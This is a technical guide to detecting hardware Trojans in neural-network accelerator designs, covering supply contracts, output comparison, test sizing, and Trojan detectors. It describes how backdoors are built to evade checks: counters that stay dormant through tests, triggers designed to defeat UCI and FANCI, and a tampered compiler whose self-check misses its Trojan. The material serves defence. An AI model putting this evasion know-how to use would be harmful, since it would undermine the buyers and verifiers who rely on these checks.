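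If the accelerator loads its weights from memory, the buyer can change them easily, but the circuit loses the savings from building them into the logic. If they are built in, the buyer has to replace them in the source and rebuild. The new circuit may then be larger or slower than the one the supplier tested, because the tools simplify the arithmetic differently for every set of weights. The supplier also can't guarantee the accuracy of a network it has never seen.

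### Using more than one supplier

Dividing the layers among several suppliers limits what each one knows, but gives more companies an opportunity to tamper. If each of three suppliers independently had a 1% chance of tampering, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99³, or just under 3%. The 1% is only illustrative, but adding suppliers raises the overall chance for any figure between 0% and 100%.

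It is better to separate work on the model from work on the hardware. If the buyer or one company quantises the network and a different company builds the circuit, neither can create both halves of a split backdoor alone. The buyer still has to make sure the hardware company does not retrain the network. The buyer can also pay a separate company to verify the design, so that the hardware company does not choose all the tests.

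The buyer can also order the same block from two independent suppliers and compare the outputs. If each supplier has an illustrative 1% chance of tampering, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. Their Trojans would also have to cause the same errors on the same images to escape the comparison. But two design houses that use the same generator, licensed memory controller or language model could both deliver the same Trojan without knowing it, so the buyer has to ask both suppliers about these shared sources before treating the designs as independent. The order also has to specify the number formats and rounding exactly, or two untampered designs will give different outputs.

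Commissioning a second design roughly doubles the price of the design work and adds little to acceptance testing if the buyer has a trusted copy of the network. The buyer can already get the correct answers by running the quantised network in software, and the two circuits will still agree if the trigger does not occur during the test. A second design is more useful if both circuits run in service and the device compares their outputs.

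### Documenting what needs protection

Accellera's *Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration Standard* (2021), known as SA-EDI, gives suppliers a common format for describing the security risks of a block. The supplier first lists the block's assets, or parts that need protection. In an accelerator, these might include the stored weights and the registers that hold its settings. For each asset, the supplier names the ports and parameters that can influence it, lists known weaknesses of that type of design, and states whether the aim is to keep the asset secret, unaltered or available.

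The buyer can check part of the supplier's documentation by regenerating the list of ports from the RTL, using the supplier's list of assets, and comparing it with the supplier's list of ports. A mismatch may mean that the RTL changed after the supplier wrote the documents, and Accellera wants the buyer and supplier to resolve it before the buyer uses the block. Accellera strongly recommends this comparison in its standard but does not require it.

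SA-EDI also works with encrypted source, but it assumes the supplier acts in good faith. A supplier who hides a Trojan will not list it, and a Trojan that needs no new port may leave the documents unchanged. Even an honest list can be wrong. IEEE's *Asset Identification for Electronic Design IP* (2024) warns that one wrongly identified or overlooked asset invalidates the rest of the documentation, and that SA-EDI gives little guidance on avoiding such mistakes. The paper proposes two methods for finding assets, but *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) still finds that much of the work is manual.

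A case study of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, shows what a buyer could learn from good documentation. It examined the block that receives configuration commands. An automated workflow based on language models identified assets such as the command data and the logic that decides where each command goes. In simulation, 30 of 31 test commands reached the accelerator's internal units without any check on who had sent them, and the other went to an unused address. The missing check is not a Trojan, and a larger chip may check the sender elsewhere. But a buyer needs to know that the block relies on the rest of the chip for this check, because otherwise the check may be left out.

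IEEE has been developing the *Standard for Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration*, a successor to Accellera's SA-EDI, as project P3164 since December 2022. According to Li's *Threat Modeling for SoC Security Design*, the new standard describes weaknesses separately from the attacks that could exploit them. The supplier must document the weaknesses but doesn't have to describe the attacks. The buyer then decides which weaknesses matter in its product and verifies the protections against them. Li's slides give the second quarter of 2026 as the target for public review. Until IEEE publishes the final standard, a contract can refer to SA-EDI.

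Official guidance on supply chains is more general. In the United States, the standards agency NIST covers supplier risk management in Special Publication 800-161, and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a framework in 2023 for hardware bills of materials, which list a product's components and where they come from. For an accelerator, the buyer should extend the list to licensed blocks and design tools, because a parts list for the board would include the FPGA but not the circuit inside it. The list helps a buyer find out whether a newly discovered problem affects its device, but it does not show that the listed items are not malicious.

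### The order for the running example

The buyer of the LeNet-sized classifier trained the network in-house and has a trusted reference, so splitting the layers or paying for a second design would cost more than it is worth. The money would be better spent on an independent engineer who can read the source and build the bitstream. The buyer should quantise the network before placing the order, keep a hash of the result and forbid the design house to retrain it. It should also hold back the acceptance images. Withholding the final weights is optional, and makes most sense if the independent engineer has time to test the rebuilt circuit thoroughly.

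The order would then include these deliverables:

| Deliverable | What the buyer needs it for |
|---|---|
| Unencrypted C++ and the RTL generated from it | Reading, simulating and proving properties of the design |
| Build scripts, timing requirements, tool versions and settings | Building the bitstream in-house |
| The supplier's netlist and bitstream | Comparison with the buyer's own build |
| A table of the weights and biases as exact fixed-point numbers, with an explanation of any merged layers | Comparison with the quantised network |
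| All ten logits as outputs of the device | Finding errors that leave the predicted class unchanged |
| The exact number of clock cycles per image and the amount of logic and memory in each layer | Finding unexplained delays or circuitry |
| A list of everything that keeps a value from one image to the next, with the reason | Finding counters and other stored triggers |
| The origin and version of every licensed block, generator and language model used | Tracing shared suppliers and later security warnings |
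| SA-EDI files, or a plain list of ports that can change weights, scores or settings | Deciding which connections to protect |
| The supplier's tests and their results | Repeating the tests and finding gaps |

The contract should let the buyer reject the design without having to prove malice if its logits differ from those of the quantised network or if the supplier cannot explain part of the circuit. The same terms should apply to every later update, since a supplier could deliver a clean first version and add a Trojan in the second.

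## Comparing the delivered design with the original network

A buyer who trained the network can calculate the output the delivered design should give for any image. The simplest check is therefore to run the same images through the original network and the design and compare the results. This finds most honest mistakes. It also exposes any Trojan that becomes active during the test, as long as the buyer doesn't dismiss the difference as rounding, but it can't detect a Trojan that stays inactive.

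### Comparing every layer

Many comparisons check only the network's final output. Fast Machine Learning's tutorial *Part 7c* runs a quantised network in software, in hls4ml's emulation and on an FPGA board, and compares the accuracy of the three. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two versions behave the same, because they can make the same number of errors on different images. Some tools can also compare the values inside the network, but only if the user turns this option on. PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025) gives the extra running time as the reason. The chip maker D-Robotics' checker also leaves the option off by default, according to *The hb_verifier Tool*.

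Odetola and colleagues' 2L-3W ("2-Level 3-Way") method compares every layer. For the level that concerns only the software, they passed 1,000 correctly classified digits through LeNet in Caffe and recorded the smallest and largest value at every position in every layer. They then checked that the values for a new image fell within these ranges.

At the other level, they ran the new image through the Caffe model, a simulation of the C++ design, and the finished circuit on an FPGA board. Each version of the network wrote its layer outputs to a file, and a script compared the files value by value. LeNet requires 5,814 comparisons per image, including 3,456 for the first convolutional layer and ten for the final scores.

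The pattern of mismatches helps locate a fault. If the simulation's output differs from Caffe's, the fault is probably in the C++ code, and the first layer where they differ is the place to start looking. If the simulation matches Caffe but the board does not, something changed during synthesis or later, or the board is running a different file. But malicious C++ code would affect both the simulation and the board, so comparing only those two cannot show that a design is safe.

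Odetola and colleagues give each layer a similarity score. If a_i is a value from Caffe, b_i the matching value from the design and n the number of values in the layer, their formula amounts to

score = (1/n) · Σ_i min(|a_i|, |b_i|) / max(|a_i|, |b_i|)

A value that is 10% too small contributes 0.9 instead of 1 to a layer's score. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, LeNet's layers scored between 0.97 and 1.00. With 8-bit weights and 24-bit layer outputs, the scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.84, although the predictions for 100 test images stayed the same. The paper also gives a range of 0.65 to 0.84 for its CIFAR-10 network, but the table for that network repeats the full-precision scores, so only the LeNet figures are usable.

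In both LeNet designs, the printed values from the simulation and the board agree to the last digit. A buyer can therefore reasonably require the simulation and the board to match exactly, even if both differ from the floating-point original.

The method is a debugging aid. Engineers can use a low score to identify which layer to fix, but Odetola and colleagues do not say what score counts as too low, and they did not test the method on any Trojans.

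Reading a layer's values from a board also takes preparation. The 2L-3W design has a separate output port for every layer and a block behind each port that copies the data to memory. A normal accelerator doesn't need these, and a test version with extra ports is not the circuit the buyer will use. A buyer with source code can more easily compare the layers in simulation, where every signal is visible, and compare only the logits on the board. FINN's *Functional Verification* explains how to record the data entering and leaving each layer during a FINN simulation.

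Comparing the delivered design with the original network layer by layer reveals more about an error than comparing only their logits, but it does not make a Trojan more likely to activate.

### Errors that an average hides

The published LeNet results seem to contain an error that the score did not reflect. The paper lists 30 values from the second convolutional layer of the full-precision design, and all are about 0.61 lower than in Caffe. Rounding cannot explain this, because 32-bit floating-point numbers are accurate to about seven digits and the printed values from the previous layer match. A wrong bias would produce this kind of constant shift. Most of the values are in the hundreds, so the layer still scored 0.98, and Odetola and colleagues counted the mapping as a success.

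The formula also ignores signs, so 5 and −5 count as identical. It is undefined when both values are zero, which is common after ReLU. The script must handle such cases differently, because two layers of the CIFAR-10 network have scores slightly above 1, which the formula cannot produce.

For a buyer worried about tampering, the biggest problem is that the score is an average, so changing a few values hardly affects it. Setting one of the 3,456 values in LeNet's first layer to zero lowers the score by less than 0.0003, and Clements and Lao needed to alter only about two neurons to cause a wrong answer. The buyer should therefore look at the largest single difference in each layer, signs included.

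### How much difference to allow

If the reference is the original floating-point network, the buyer has to allow some difference between its outputs and those of the delivered design. Toolmakers often let the user decide how much. Tenstorrent's *Verification*, for example, describes checking whether the outputs are "sufficiently similar" and lets the user define the term. A sample script from Huawei for 16-bit floating-point numbers allows a difference of 0.1% of the expected value plus 0.00001, so a logit of 8 could be off by about 0.008.

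Quantised designs need a far larger tolerance. Each value in LeNet's first layer is a sum of 25 products plus a bias. If the pixels lie between 0 and 1 and the weights have four binary places, rounding moves each weight by at most 1/32, so the sum of products can be off by at most 25/32, or about 0.78. But the 25 errors will rarely all have the same sign. If they are independent and every pixel is 1, the standard deviation of the total error is only about 0.09. A tolerance of 0.09 would cause frequent false alarms, but a tolerance of 0.78 would leave an attacker almost nine times as much room.

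Schulte and colleagues warn that badly chosen number formats introduce errors that accumulate from layer to layer. They also describe a less obvious source of error in the tables hls4ml uses to look up functions such as the sigmoid. If the user makes a table too small, hls4ml drops the lowest bits of the input.

A delivered design can keep every logit within the buyer's tolerance and still predict the wrong class. Suppose the buyer accepts logits that are off by up to 0.1. An attacker could lower the highest logit from 8.20 to 8.11 and raise the second highest from 8.05 to 8.14. Both changes would pass, but the predicted class would be different. If the tolerance is t, this can happen only when the two highest logits in the original network's output are no more than 2t apart. The buyer should therefore compare the predicted classes too and examine every image for which they differ.

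It is also risky to set the tolerance just wide enough for the delivered design to pass, because that lets the supplier decide how much error is normal. The buyer should calculate the tolerance from the number formats or measure it on a design from another source.

A buyer who settled on the quantised network before ordering needs no tolerance when comparing outputs and can reject the design over one wrong bit in one logit, because hls4ml can reproduce such a network exactly. Since version 1.2.0, hls4ml has been able to work out the number formats for the whole design automatically, and it then ignores any that the user has set by hand.

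The software reference has to be exact as well. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only 24 significant binary digits, so if the circuit adds wider numbers, the buyer should calculate the reference with integers. The buyer's order also has to state what happens when a sum overflows, or a design without malicious changes may fail the comparison.

### Why FINN's check misses a counter

FINN, the compiler that Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut altered to insert their Trojan, has a built-in check that compares a design's output with the expected output. The user supplies a test input and the expected output, and FINN runs the input through the design at selected stages and reports success or failure. According to FINN's *Command Line Entry*, the check is meant to catch faulty designs caused by bugs or unsupported features.

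FINN's *Builder* lists five stages at which this check can run. It runs only if the user requests it, and it normally saves only the final output. Four of the stages come before FINN generates the C++ code for the hardware, the step where the altered version adds the Trojan. Only the last stage, an RTL simulation of the assembled design, includes the malicious code, and no stage covers the bitstream.

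Even the RTL simulation misses the Trojan, because every check starts with a reset and the counter never gets past one, however many times the check is repeated. Ahmed and colleagues say the check supports only one input, but FINN's documentation recommends, rather than requires, a single input, because simulating RTL can take a long time.

Another weakness of the check is that it is part of the installation the attacker altered. An attacker could also change it to report success regardless of the result, but this attack did not need to. A buyer who suspects the compiler should take the RTL it generated, simulate it with a different program, and use a script written in-house to compare the outputs. The simulation should process a few dozen images in a row without a reset, although simulation is too slow to expose a counter set to a million.

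### How long a counter can wait

A finished board is much faster. Ahmed and colleagues measured 1,995 images per second for their clean CIFAR-10 design, or about 172 million a day. Their smaller MNIST design processed 737,655 per second. The table shows how long each design would take to process a given number of images at full speed.

| Images before the Trojan activates | CIFAR-10 design | MNIST design |
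|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 8 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| 1 billion | 5.8 days | 23 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 16 years | 16 days |

The CIFAR-10 design would need 25 days to run through a 32-bit image counter, which can count to about 4.3 billion. Each additional bit doubles the time, so a buyer can rule out short counters by testing for long enough, but cannot rule out every longer one.

However, the test only has to cover more images than the device will process in service, not outlast every possible counter. A production-line camera that checks one item per second needs almost five and a half years to take 172 million pictures. If the Trojan counts images, one day of testing at full speed would therefore cover that period.

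If the Trojan counts clock cycles instead, a day of testing covers only a day of use, because the counter runs no faster during the test. The buyer can partly compensate by testing the device continuously for a week and then, in service, switching it off and reloading the bitstream every few days. A counter that loses its value when the power goes off would never get further than it did during the test. This does not help if the Trojan can store its count somewhere permanent.

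The buyer can calculate the correct logits for a few thousand images once in software and send those images to the board repeatedly, instead of running 172 million images through the software. Repeating images does not help detect a trigger that depends on the image, so a test for that kind of trigger needs new images.

### How many images to test

If a share p of ordinary images sets off a Trojan, a test with n random images misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the buyer needs

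n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The next table gives the number of images and the time the CIFAR-10 design would need to process them.

| Share of images that trigger the Trojan | Images for a 95% chance | Time at 1,995 images per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | Less than 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5 seconds |
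| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 25 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 17 days |

The 2.5% rate is the lowest that Odetola and Hasan measured for their Trojan in LeNet's first layer. At that rate, the 100 images in the 2L-3W experiments would have had a 92% chance of triggering it. A buyer who wants a 99% chance of triggering the Trojan, instead of 95%, needs about 4.6/p images, which is roughly 50% more.

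By the same formula, if 10,000 random images produce no mismatch, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such images trigger a visible error. If only half of the triggered images produce a difference the buyer would notice, the test needs twice as many images to bound the trigger rate as tightly. The buyer needs fewer images when comparing logits exactly, and more when the comparison allows a wide tolerance or the device reports only the predicted class.

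In practice, the supply of images is likely to limit the test long before the board's speed does. The MNIST dataset contains 70,000 digits. The board can test all of them in less than a second, which gives a 95% chance of finding a trigger that about 1 in 23,000 digits activates. For the same chance of finding a trigger that one in a million digits activates, the buyer would have to collect or generate almost three million more digits. Rotating and shifting existing ones is easy, but the result then applies to rotated and shifted digits, which may not match the digits the device will receive.

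### When the attacker chooses the trigger

All of this assumes that the trigger occurs among ordinary images at some fixed rate. But an attacker who can show the device a chosen image can use a trigger that ordinary images never contain.

Testing with random images is no better. Suppose the trigger is a 3-by-3 square in one corner of a grey image, and each of its nine pixels must have a particular one of 256 shades. A random image has a 1 in 256^9 chance of matching, or about 1 in 5 · 10^21. Even the fast MNIST design would need about 600 million years to have a 95% chance of a match. A trigger that accepts a range of shades is easier to hit, but the buyer does not know the range.

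### Directed tests

Directed test generation creates or selects inputs to exercise parts of a design that ordinary inputs rarely reach. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) develops such tests to detect altered parameters in neural networks. A single image uses only some of a network's weights, because ReLU sets many activations to zero and a weight multiplied by zero has no effect. If someone has changed one of those unused weights, the network will still give the right answer for that image.

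They count a parameter as activated by an image if a tiny change in the parameter would change the network's output, meaning that the gradient of the output with respect to that parameter is not zero. For functions such as tanh, which flatten out without becoming completely flat, the gradient has to exceed a small threshold. The coverage of a set of tests is the share of all parameters that at least one test activates.

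On average, an image of random noise activated only 13% of the parameters in the MNIST network tested and 12% in the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 46% and 36% for an image from the training data. Random noise is therefore a poor way to detect even an ordinary altered weight, let alone a hidden trigger.

To build a small test set, Luo and colleagues repeatedly picked the training image that activated the most parameters not yet covered. On CIFAR-10, 20 images chosen this way covered 82% of the parameters, and 10,000 covered only 4 percentage points more. They then generated artificial images aimed at the remaining parameters. Starting from a blank image, their program adjusted the pixels step by step until the part of the network not yet covered assigned the image to a chosen class. Thirty tests from the combined method covered 92% of the parameters, compared with 84% for 30 training images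 alone.

They then altered the parameters of each network in three ways, 10,000 times each: one large change, many small changes, and random noise. Fifty tests exposed between 95.2% and 98.1% of the alterations. An older method that tries to activate every neuron, without regard to individual weights, caught between 82.6% and 92.6% with the same number of tests. It does worse because two connected neurons may be active only in different tests, in which case a change to the weight between them goes unnoticed.

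These tests suit a buyer who cannot read the weights because the tools have built them into the logic. They should also work fairly well against the Trojan by Warnecke and colleagues once it starts replacing weights inside the chip, since it uses the replacements for every image. But in a quantised circuit, later rounding can cancel out a very small change, so the detection rates may be lower.

Luo and colleagues assume that an honest vendor writes the tests and someone else tampers with the network on its way to the customer. A dishonest vendor, however, could leave out the revealing tests. The buyer in the running example has the network, so it can generate the tests in-house. But even tests that cover every parameter might not activate a Trojan in the surrounding circuitry, because its trigger may not depend on the weights.

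Other directed methods look for rare signals in the circuit, but they usually need the netlist to know which signals are rare. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, developed a method that doesn't need the netlist, for finished processors whose design the buyer cannot see. They simulated an open-source processor running ordinary programs and identified internal events that seldom occurred. A language model then wrote test programs to cause those events and revised them when they failed. The researchers ran the programs on two other processors, which they treated as closed. The tests covered more than 80% of the possible triggers based on the rarest 5% of events.

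Hasan and colleagues did not test neural accelerators, but a similar approach might be easier with them. Every faithful circuit for the same quantised network must produce the same layer outputs, so the buyer can use software to find which values are rare, without needing a netlist. The file of smallest and largest values from the 2L-3W method would be a good starting point because it shows which values 1,000 ordinary images never reached. The buyer could then adjust an image's pixels, much as Luo and colleagues did, to push a layer's output into an unusual range.

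Such tests would target triggers like the one by Odetola and Hasan, which monitors a single value in a feature map. They would not help against triggers based on a counter. Triggers that combine several values are much harder to cover. If the buyer divides the range of each value into 20 parts, three values have 8,000 combinations for every choice of three positions, and the buyer may not know which combinations a real image could produce.

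## Searching the design files for hidden logic

A trigger that needs three particular values at once is hard to set off with test images, but the logic that recognises those values has to be in the design. An inspector with the RTL or a netlist can look for that logic without activating it. Nobody can read thousands of lines with equal care, so inspectors use programs to pick out suspicious parts, which they then judge themselves. Such a program helps only if it misses few Trojans and flags little harmless logic.

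### Looking for logic that does nothing

The earliest rules came from research on processors. A Trojan has to stay inactive during testing, so *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) proposed flagging any logic the tests never use. Its method, unused circuit identification (UCI), lists every pair of signals in which the second depends on the first, then simulates the design with the ordinary verification tests. If the two signals are equal in every test, a wire could replace the logic between them, so UCI flags that logic.

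Suppose a Trojan in the LeNet-sized classifier passes each logit on unchanged unless a certain mark appears in the image. If no test image contains the mark, each logit is the same before and after the Trojan in every test, so UCI flags the logic in between. UCI would also flag harmless logic that caps a sum to prevent overflow if no test image produced a sum large enough to be capped.

Hicks and colleagues expected false alarms of this kind. Their system, BlueChip, removed all the flagged logic from a processor and used software to emulate any removed part that turned out to be needed. An accelerator built for one network has no instructions for software to emulate, so its buyer can use the method to flag suspicious logic but not to replace it.

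A year later, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues showed in *Defeating UCI* that attackers could get past the rule. They searched systematically through very small circuits and found some that hide a malicious function even though no two dependent signals stay equal during testing. They built one into an open-source processor, where it gave full control to any program that knew a secret sequence. More tests would not have exposed it, because the researchers had assumed in their search that the tests already covered every input except the trigger. They saw no easy fix for any rule that defines correct behaviour by test cases alone.

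Two methods from 2013 looked for the trigger more directly. *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) searched pieces of logic for inputs that made no difference in any test. In the example, the signal that indicates the mark stays at zero during testing, so a circuit that ignored it would have passed the same tests.

The other method, FANCI, needs no tests. It estimates how much influence each input of a piece of logic has on the output. If the output depends on n one-bit inputs, the influence of one of them is

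influence = (number of settings of the other inputs for which flipping this one flips the output) / 2^(n−1)

A trigger that compares nine 8-bit pixels with fixed shades has 72 input bits. Flipping one bit changes the result only if the other 71 already match, so each bit's influence is 1/2^71, or about 4 · 10^-22. In an adder, flipping the lowest bit of one number always flips the lowest bit of the sum, so its influence on that bit is 1.

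FANCI flags wires whose inputs have very little influence, but harmless logic can have weak inputs too. A circuit that counts the 784 pixels of an image has to compare a 10-bit counter with a fixed number, and each bit of the counter affects the result in only 1 of 512 cases. The inspector therefore has to decide how little influence counts as suspicious. The calculation also becomes slow for logic with many inputs, and Gaikwad and colleagues say this makes FANCI hard to use on large designs.

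In 2014, three of VeriTrust's designers published Trojans that escaped both methods. Gaikwad and colleagues conclude more generally that an attacker can easily design around a rule based on one or two features. Such rules are still worth running because they may catch an attacker who didn't plan for them, but a clean result is weak evidence that a design has no Trojan.

### Detectors that learn from examples

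Researchers train learned detectors on many examples of clean and Trojaned circuits to find which combinations of features separate the two. These detectors are harder to design around because they weigh many features together.

Many of these detectors are graph neural networks. Yasaei and colleagues' GNN4TJ turns RTL into a graph whose points are signals and operations and whose connections show how data flows between them. Each point starts with a few numbers that describe its type. In every round, the network mixes each point's numbers with its neighbours', so after three rounds they reflect everything up to three steps away. The network then combines all the points' numbers into one description, which it uses to classify the circuit. Too many rounds make the points' numbers nearly identical, so developers use only a few, and the network may then miss the connection between a trigger and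 a distant payload.

A buyer rarely has clean circuits similar to the delivered one for training a detector. Gaikwad and colleagues show why this matters by putting the same type of eight-input trigger into two designs. The probability that the final trigger signal was 1 was about 2 in a million in a serial-port circuit and about 1 in a billion in the other design. A detector trained on one of these designs may therefore use the wrong cutoff for rare signals in the other.

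Their method, VIPR, avoids the problem by training a classifier on the suspect design itself. A tool inserts many known Trojans into the netlist, and VIPR labels their wires as malicious and all the original wires as normal. If the supplier has hidden a Trojan, some of the "normal" labels are wrong, but the inserted Trojans should far outnumber it, so the wrong labels should have little effect on training. The trained classifier then flags wires in the original netlist that resemble those of the inserted Trojans.

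The most useful features were how often a wire is 1, how often it changes, how hard it is to set from the circuit's inputs, and how hard it is to observe at the outputs. VIPR estimates the first two from the gates, without running any tests. For example, if eight independent signals are each 1 half the time, a gate that outputs 1 only when all eight are 1 does so in one of 256 cases.

VIPR then discards flagged wires that are not connected to other flagged wires or whose values look ordinary. This cut false positives by up to 92.85%. It also gives the inspector a small circuit to examine instead of a list of scattered wires.

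Gaikwad and colleagues tested VIPR on ten Trojaned netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of sample Trojans. In the final results, it wrongly flagged zero to six wires per netlist. It found every wire of the five combinational Trojans but missed one to four wires in four of the five sequential ones. Because all ten netlists contained a Trojan, the test did not measure how often VIPR would mistake harmless wires in a clean design for a Trojan.

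A 2025 contest at the chip design conference ICCAD did include clean designs. Cadence, the design software company that organised it, gave the teams 60 unseen netlists, 40 with a Trojan and 20 without. The teams knew the ten possible types of Trojan in advance. Even so, the top five teams raised false alarms on 30% of the clean netlists.

*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) presents LoRD, a program that did better on the same netlists without machine learning. It uses hand-written rules for the ten types. One rule looks for a group of registers that store the previous input, a comparison with fixed values, and a single register that forces a reset. LoRD classified 19 of the 20 clean netlists correctly and processed all 60 netlists in under a minute. Every team in the contest had also flagged the one clean netlist that LoRD wrongly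 flagged.

They also trained a small language model to pick out individual Trojan gates. On average, only about 20% of the gates it flagged in a netlist belonged to the Trojan, compared with 96.5% for LoRD. Hand-written rules can therefore work very well when the inspector knows what to look for, but Nader Tehrani and colleagues had the source code of the ten Trojan types when they wrote theirs, and the results don't show how well the rules would work on other types.

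### What an F1 score of 0.99 means

*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reported the most impressive recent figure, an F1 score of 0.99. Its detector reads RTL as text instead of turning it into a graph. A language model trained on hardware code converts each module, a self-contained block of RTL, into a list of numbers, and a much smaller program uses that list to classify the module.

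An F1 score combines two measures. Recall is the share of Trojaned modules that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged modules that really contain a Trojan. With recall R and precision P,

F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

and the score is high only if both are high. But precision depends on how common Trojans are in the test, and about 80% of the modules in this one contained a Trojan. A program that flagged every module without reading it would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.89. TrojanSAINT, a graph-based detector that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison, scored 0.88.

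The false-alarm rate is more useful to a buyer, and it can be calculated from the published figures. Of every 1,000 test modules, about 800 contain a Trojan and 200 are clean. With a recall of 0.99, the detector flags 792 of the 800. With a precision of 0.99, those 792 are 99% of all alarms, so another 8 alarms are on clean modules, which is 4% of the 200. The versions of TrojanLoC with a precision of 0.98 raise a false alarm on about 8% of clean modules.

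Trojans are presumably far rarer in real deliveries. If a share s of modules contains a Trojan and the false-alarm rate is f, the chance that an alarm is real is

R · s / (R · s + f · (1 − s))

The table applies this to 10,000 modules, with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 4%.

| Share of modules with a Trojan | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
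| 80% (as in the test) | 7,920 | 80 | 99% |
| 10% | 990 | 360 | 73% |
| 1% | 99 | 396 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 400 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the same detector would have an F1 score of about 0.05 because almost everything it flags is harmless, even though it still recognises Trojans as well as before.

Each module in a design can also cause a false alarm. If a design has 50 clean modules, each with an independent 4% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%. A buyer who rejected every flagged design would therefore reject most clean designs of this size.

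An alarm is therefore most useful for deciding what to read first. TrojanLoC helps here because it can also rate individual lines of code. Xiao and colleagues report that the Trojan's lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3% to 5%. Their test modules averaged only about 113 lines, and they don't say how the ranking would change in larger designs.

The higher the detector's recall, the more confident a buyer can be that an unflagged module is clean. Suppose 1% of modules contain a Trojan. With a recall of 99%, the chance that an unflagged module contains one is about 0.01%. If the detector recognises only 30% of the Trojans that real attackers would write, the chance is about 0.7%.

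Recall would probably be lower outside the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans by modifying about 4,000 clean designs from public code and teaching material. Xiao and colleagues removed telltale comments and variable names, but the detector may still have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style as well as malicious logic. Each clean design also had four Trojaned versions. If some versions of a design were in the training data and others in the test data, the detector had an easier task than it would with an unfamiliar design.

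### From serial ports to accelerators

Researchers typically test detectors on serial ports, encryption blocks and small processors. None of the scores above comes from a test on a neural network accelerator. Some of what a detector learns should still apply, because a counter or a comparison with a fixed value looks much the same in any circuit. But detection also depends on what normal logic looks like, and the normal logic in accelerators is unusual.

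One of LoRD's rules flags an output bit that depends on more than four different input numbers, because ordinary logic in the contest designs rarely combined so many. In LeNet's first layer, every activation depends on 25 pixels, so the rule could falsely flag the whole layer if the circuit adds up the products without storing intermediate results. Fixed values are also likely to cause false alarms. They can reveal a trigger in an encryption block, but an accelerator with its weights built into the logic contains many legitimate ones.

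A detector can fail badly on unfamiliar designs. When Xiao and colleagues ran GNN4TJ on their benchmark, it could not process 14% of the designs. On the rest, its recall was 0.20 and its precision was 0.66. If those designs had the same mix of clean and Trojaned designs as the full test, these figures imply that it flagged about 40% of the clean ones, twice the rate at which it flagged Trojaned ones.

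Even if the benchmark closely matched the buyer's design, attackers could still adapt to the detector. FANCI's developers warned in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) that results on benchmarks and known attacks do not always carry over to a live contest with an attacker. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TrojanGYM* that learned detectors do much worse on Trojans adapted to them and that retraining recovers only part of the loss.

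Buyers can measure a detector's false-alarm rate by using clean copies of hls4ml or FINN to generate dozens of accelerators about the size of the supplier's, then running the detector on them. If it flags 15 of 50, an alarm on the supplier's design is weak evidence of hidden logic. The generated designs can also serve as training examples. VIPR needs no clean examples, but it would be worth running on them too, to see what it reports on designs with no hidden logic.

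An accelerator's regularity also makes some searches easier. The circuits for different channels of a layer should have the same structure apart from their weights, so an inspector can compare them and look for any that differ. This works less well if the design tools have simplified the arithmetic separately for each weight.

An engineer can also write LoRD-style rules for the published attacks on accelerators. These rules can search for a comparison that controls a switch on the logits, a second source of weights, or a connection that skips layers without a reason. In a feed-forward network, the most useful rule may be one that lists every register that keeps its value from one image to the next and traces whether it can affect a logit. The inspector can compare this list with the list the supplier had to deliver. Tracing finds possible connections, many of them harmless, but the inspector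 needs proof methods to show that a register can never change an answer.

### Language models as reviewers

The easiest way to search RTL is to give it to a general language model and ask whether it contains a Trojan. Xiao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It found 94% of the Trojaned modules with a precision of 0.99, which works out to a false-alarm rate of just under 4%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini missed 15%. TrojanLoC's best versions had about the same false-alarm rate as GPT-4o but missed only about 1% of the Trojans, compared with GPT-4o's 6%. Current general models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so they would probably do better on the same modules.

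A language model can also explain why it flagged a design, rather than only giving a score. The buyer should ask it for the exact lines that form the trigger and the payload, and for an input that would activate them. An engineer can then simulate the design with that input. Removing the comments before running the model is sensible, because the supplier wrote them and they may mislead the model.

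In their survey of AI-assisted verification, Hasan and colleagues warn that language models can make up findings and that engineers need to confirm them by simulation or formal reasoning. Some tools they review address this by combining a language model with conventional analysis. LASHED, for example, pairs one with a program that scans the RTL for known kinds of weakness.

In a case study of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, an automated workflow generated a description of how an untrusted sender might misuse the block that receives configuration commands. It then derived test commands from that description, including one for each of the block's 17 mapped destinations. In simulation, the block passed commands on without checking who had sent them, which confirmed the suspected weakness.

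An engineer can verify the finding in the source code. The signal that marks the block as ready for a command is permanently set to 1, and the 50-bit command format has no field for the sender's access rights. The workflow's suggested fixes were to check access before commands reach the block, or to add the missing information so that the block can check access itself.

The workflow examined the public version of NVDLA for weaknesses in access control and found no Trojan. The researchers had not planted one, so the study does not show whether the workflow would recognise a Trojan. It does show that a language model can notice when something is missing from a design. A Trojan detector that looks for added logic would have no reason to flag a missing check, although an attacker could exploit the gap just as well.

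This weakness matters less to the buyer in the running example, because a circuit built for one fixed network may have no configuration commands, or only a few for starting and resetting it. A programmable accelerator that shares a chip with other processors needs this kind of review much more.

### A detector with its own backdoor

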